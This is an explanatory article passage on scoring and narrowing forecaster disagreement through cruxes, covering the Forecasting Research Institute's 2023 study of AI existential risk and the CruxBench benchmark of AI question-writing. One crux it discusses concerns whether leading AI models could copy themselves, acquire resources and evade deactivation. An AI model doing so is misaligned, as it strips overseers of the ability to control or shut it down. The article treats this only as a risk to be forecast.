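This is another reason to score disagreements by cause, since a cause with a large effect can be detected with far fewer questions. If the side that holds a decisive document gains an average of 20 points per question, about 35 questions are enough even with a standard deviation of 42. Some causes can be established without statistics, as when the analyst read the rules and found that the lawyer had counted a provisional deal.

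### Questions that will not resolve for decades

Scoring forecasts doesn't help with a question about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes threats to humanity's survival as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. One response is to look for cruxes, which here are questions that resolve sooner and whose answers would change the two sides' forecasts and perhaps bring them together.

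One measure of a crux is its value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty that learning the answer would remove on average:

value of information = *H*(*p*) − [*q* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)]

Here *p* is the current forecast for the distant question, *q* is the chance that the crux resolves Yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the forecasts that would follow a Yes and a No. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty and is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Suppose Alice gives 20% for the distant event and 35% for the crux, and would move to 28% after a Yes and to 15.7% after a No. Learning how the crux resolves would reduce her uncertainty from 0.722 bits to 0.707 on average, which is about 2% of the reduction she would get from learning the final answer.

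A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once the crux resolves. It is negative if they expect the disagreement to grow. Both measures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), which reports on a 2023 adversarial collaboration by the Forecasting Research Institute, a project in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

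*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives for persuasive arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters. The 2023 project brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned that it might. They read, talked and forecast for eight weeks. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after GPT-4's release.

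Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the disagreement. The participants then proposed cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and gave forecasts for 33 of them. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The typical pair on this crux was a sceptic the report calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael.

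| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the crux a 15% chance of resolving Yes and Yael gave it 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22%. Weighting the gaps after a Yes and after a No by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. By their own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. A Yes would widen the gap, so the crux narrows it on average only because a No is more likely and would reassure Yael.

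A forecaster's possible future forecasts must average out to the present one, which limits how likely any crux is to change a forecast by much. A sceptic at 0.1%, for example, can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The shares of a disagreement that different cruxes explain also can't simply be added up. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the cruxes are probably related, and that nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises at once.

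Resolving some cruxes would drive the sides further apart. One participant, Riley, gave a 30% chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 15% if prominent AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would not change her estimate either way. Because the researchers are unlikely to halve their estimates, the expected gap between Riley and Claire would grow from 30 to about 33 points. Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group.

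People on the same side also read the same evidence differently. Some concerned participants would worry more if testers found the dangerous abilities, because it would mean AI was advancing quickly, while others would worry less, because it would mean the tests worked.

Changing the question revealed more than any single crux did. When the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or in well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong and what counts as a catastrophe. An analyst with an AI forecast and an expert forecast for 2100 could easily vary the question in the same way, by asking both sides about 2050 and 2200 and about milder and more severe versions of the event.

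Accuracy on near-term questions has not yet shown which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference.

The method also depends on good forecasts of the cruxes, and forecasts about AI have a poor record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As an example, Alexander cites the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year.

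### Cruxes for AI forecasters

The 2023 project had only human participants. The closest work on AI forecasters tests whether they can find informative questions. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, they asked for a nearer-term question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. They measured how far the original question's market price moved between the day before the new question's answer became known and the day after.

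The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, which is like a price moving from 50% to about 57%. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits (50% to 55%), and picking the best moment with hindsight 0.129 (50% to 71%). Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random, though newer models have since replaced them. Opus's questions were still useful, because when three other models learned the answers to them, their average Brier score on the original questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

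The wording of a question mattered as much as its subject. One forecast question was whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. To inform that forecast, one model asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would both arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and moved it by 0.002 bits. Among closely similar pairs of questions that both set a numerical threshold, 24% resolved differently.

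A question can move the market without bringing an AI and an expert closer together. Measuring whether a crux would narrow their disagreement requires each side's forecast for the distant event if the crux resolves Yes and if it resolves No. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in a test about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters, and the institute is preparing a new benchmark. No published study seems to have had an AI forecaster and a human expert search for cruxes together.

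Until better evidence arrives, an analyst can at least check that an AI's conditional forecasts are consistent. Suppose the AI gives Alice's first three numbers: 20% for the distant event, 35% for the crux, and 28% for the event after a Yes. Its forecast for the event after a No should then be 15.7%. If the AI, asked separately, gives 20% after a No, its answers imply a 22.8% chance of the event instead of the original 20%. That 2.8-point difference is larger than the effect of a crux that closes one point of a gap, so it could hide that effect.

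The question must also be conditional, not causal. A recession may be more likely if the central bank cuts interest rates, because central banks tend to cut when the economy is weak, even though the cut itself makes one less likely. A forecast for a crux should reflect everything a cut would reveal about the economy. Someone deciding whether to cut needs the causal forecast, which can't be checked against ordinary outcomes because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on both kinds of forecast in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.
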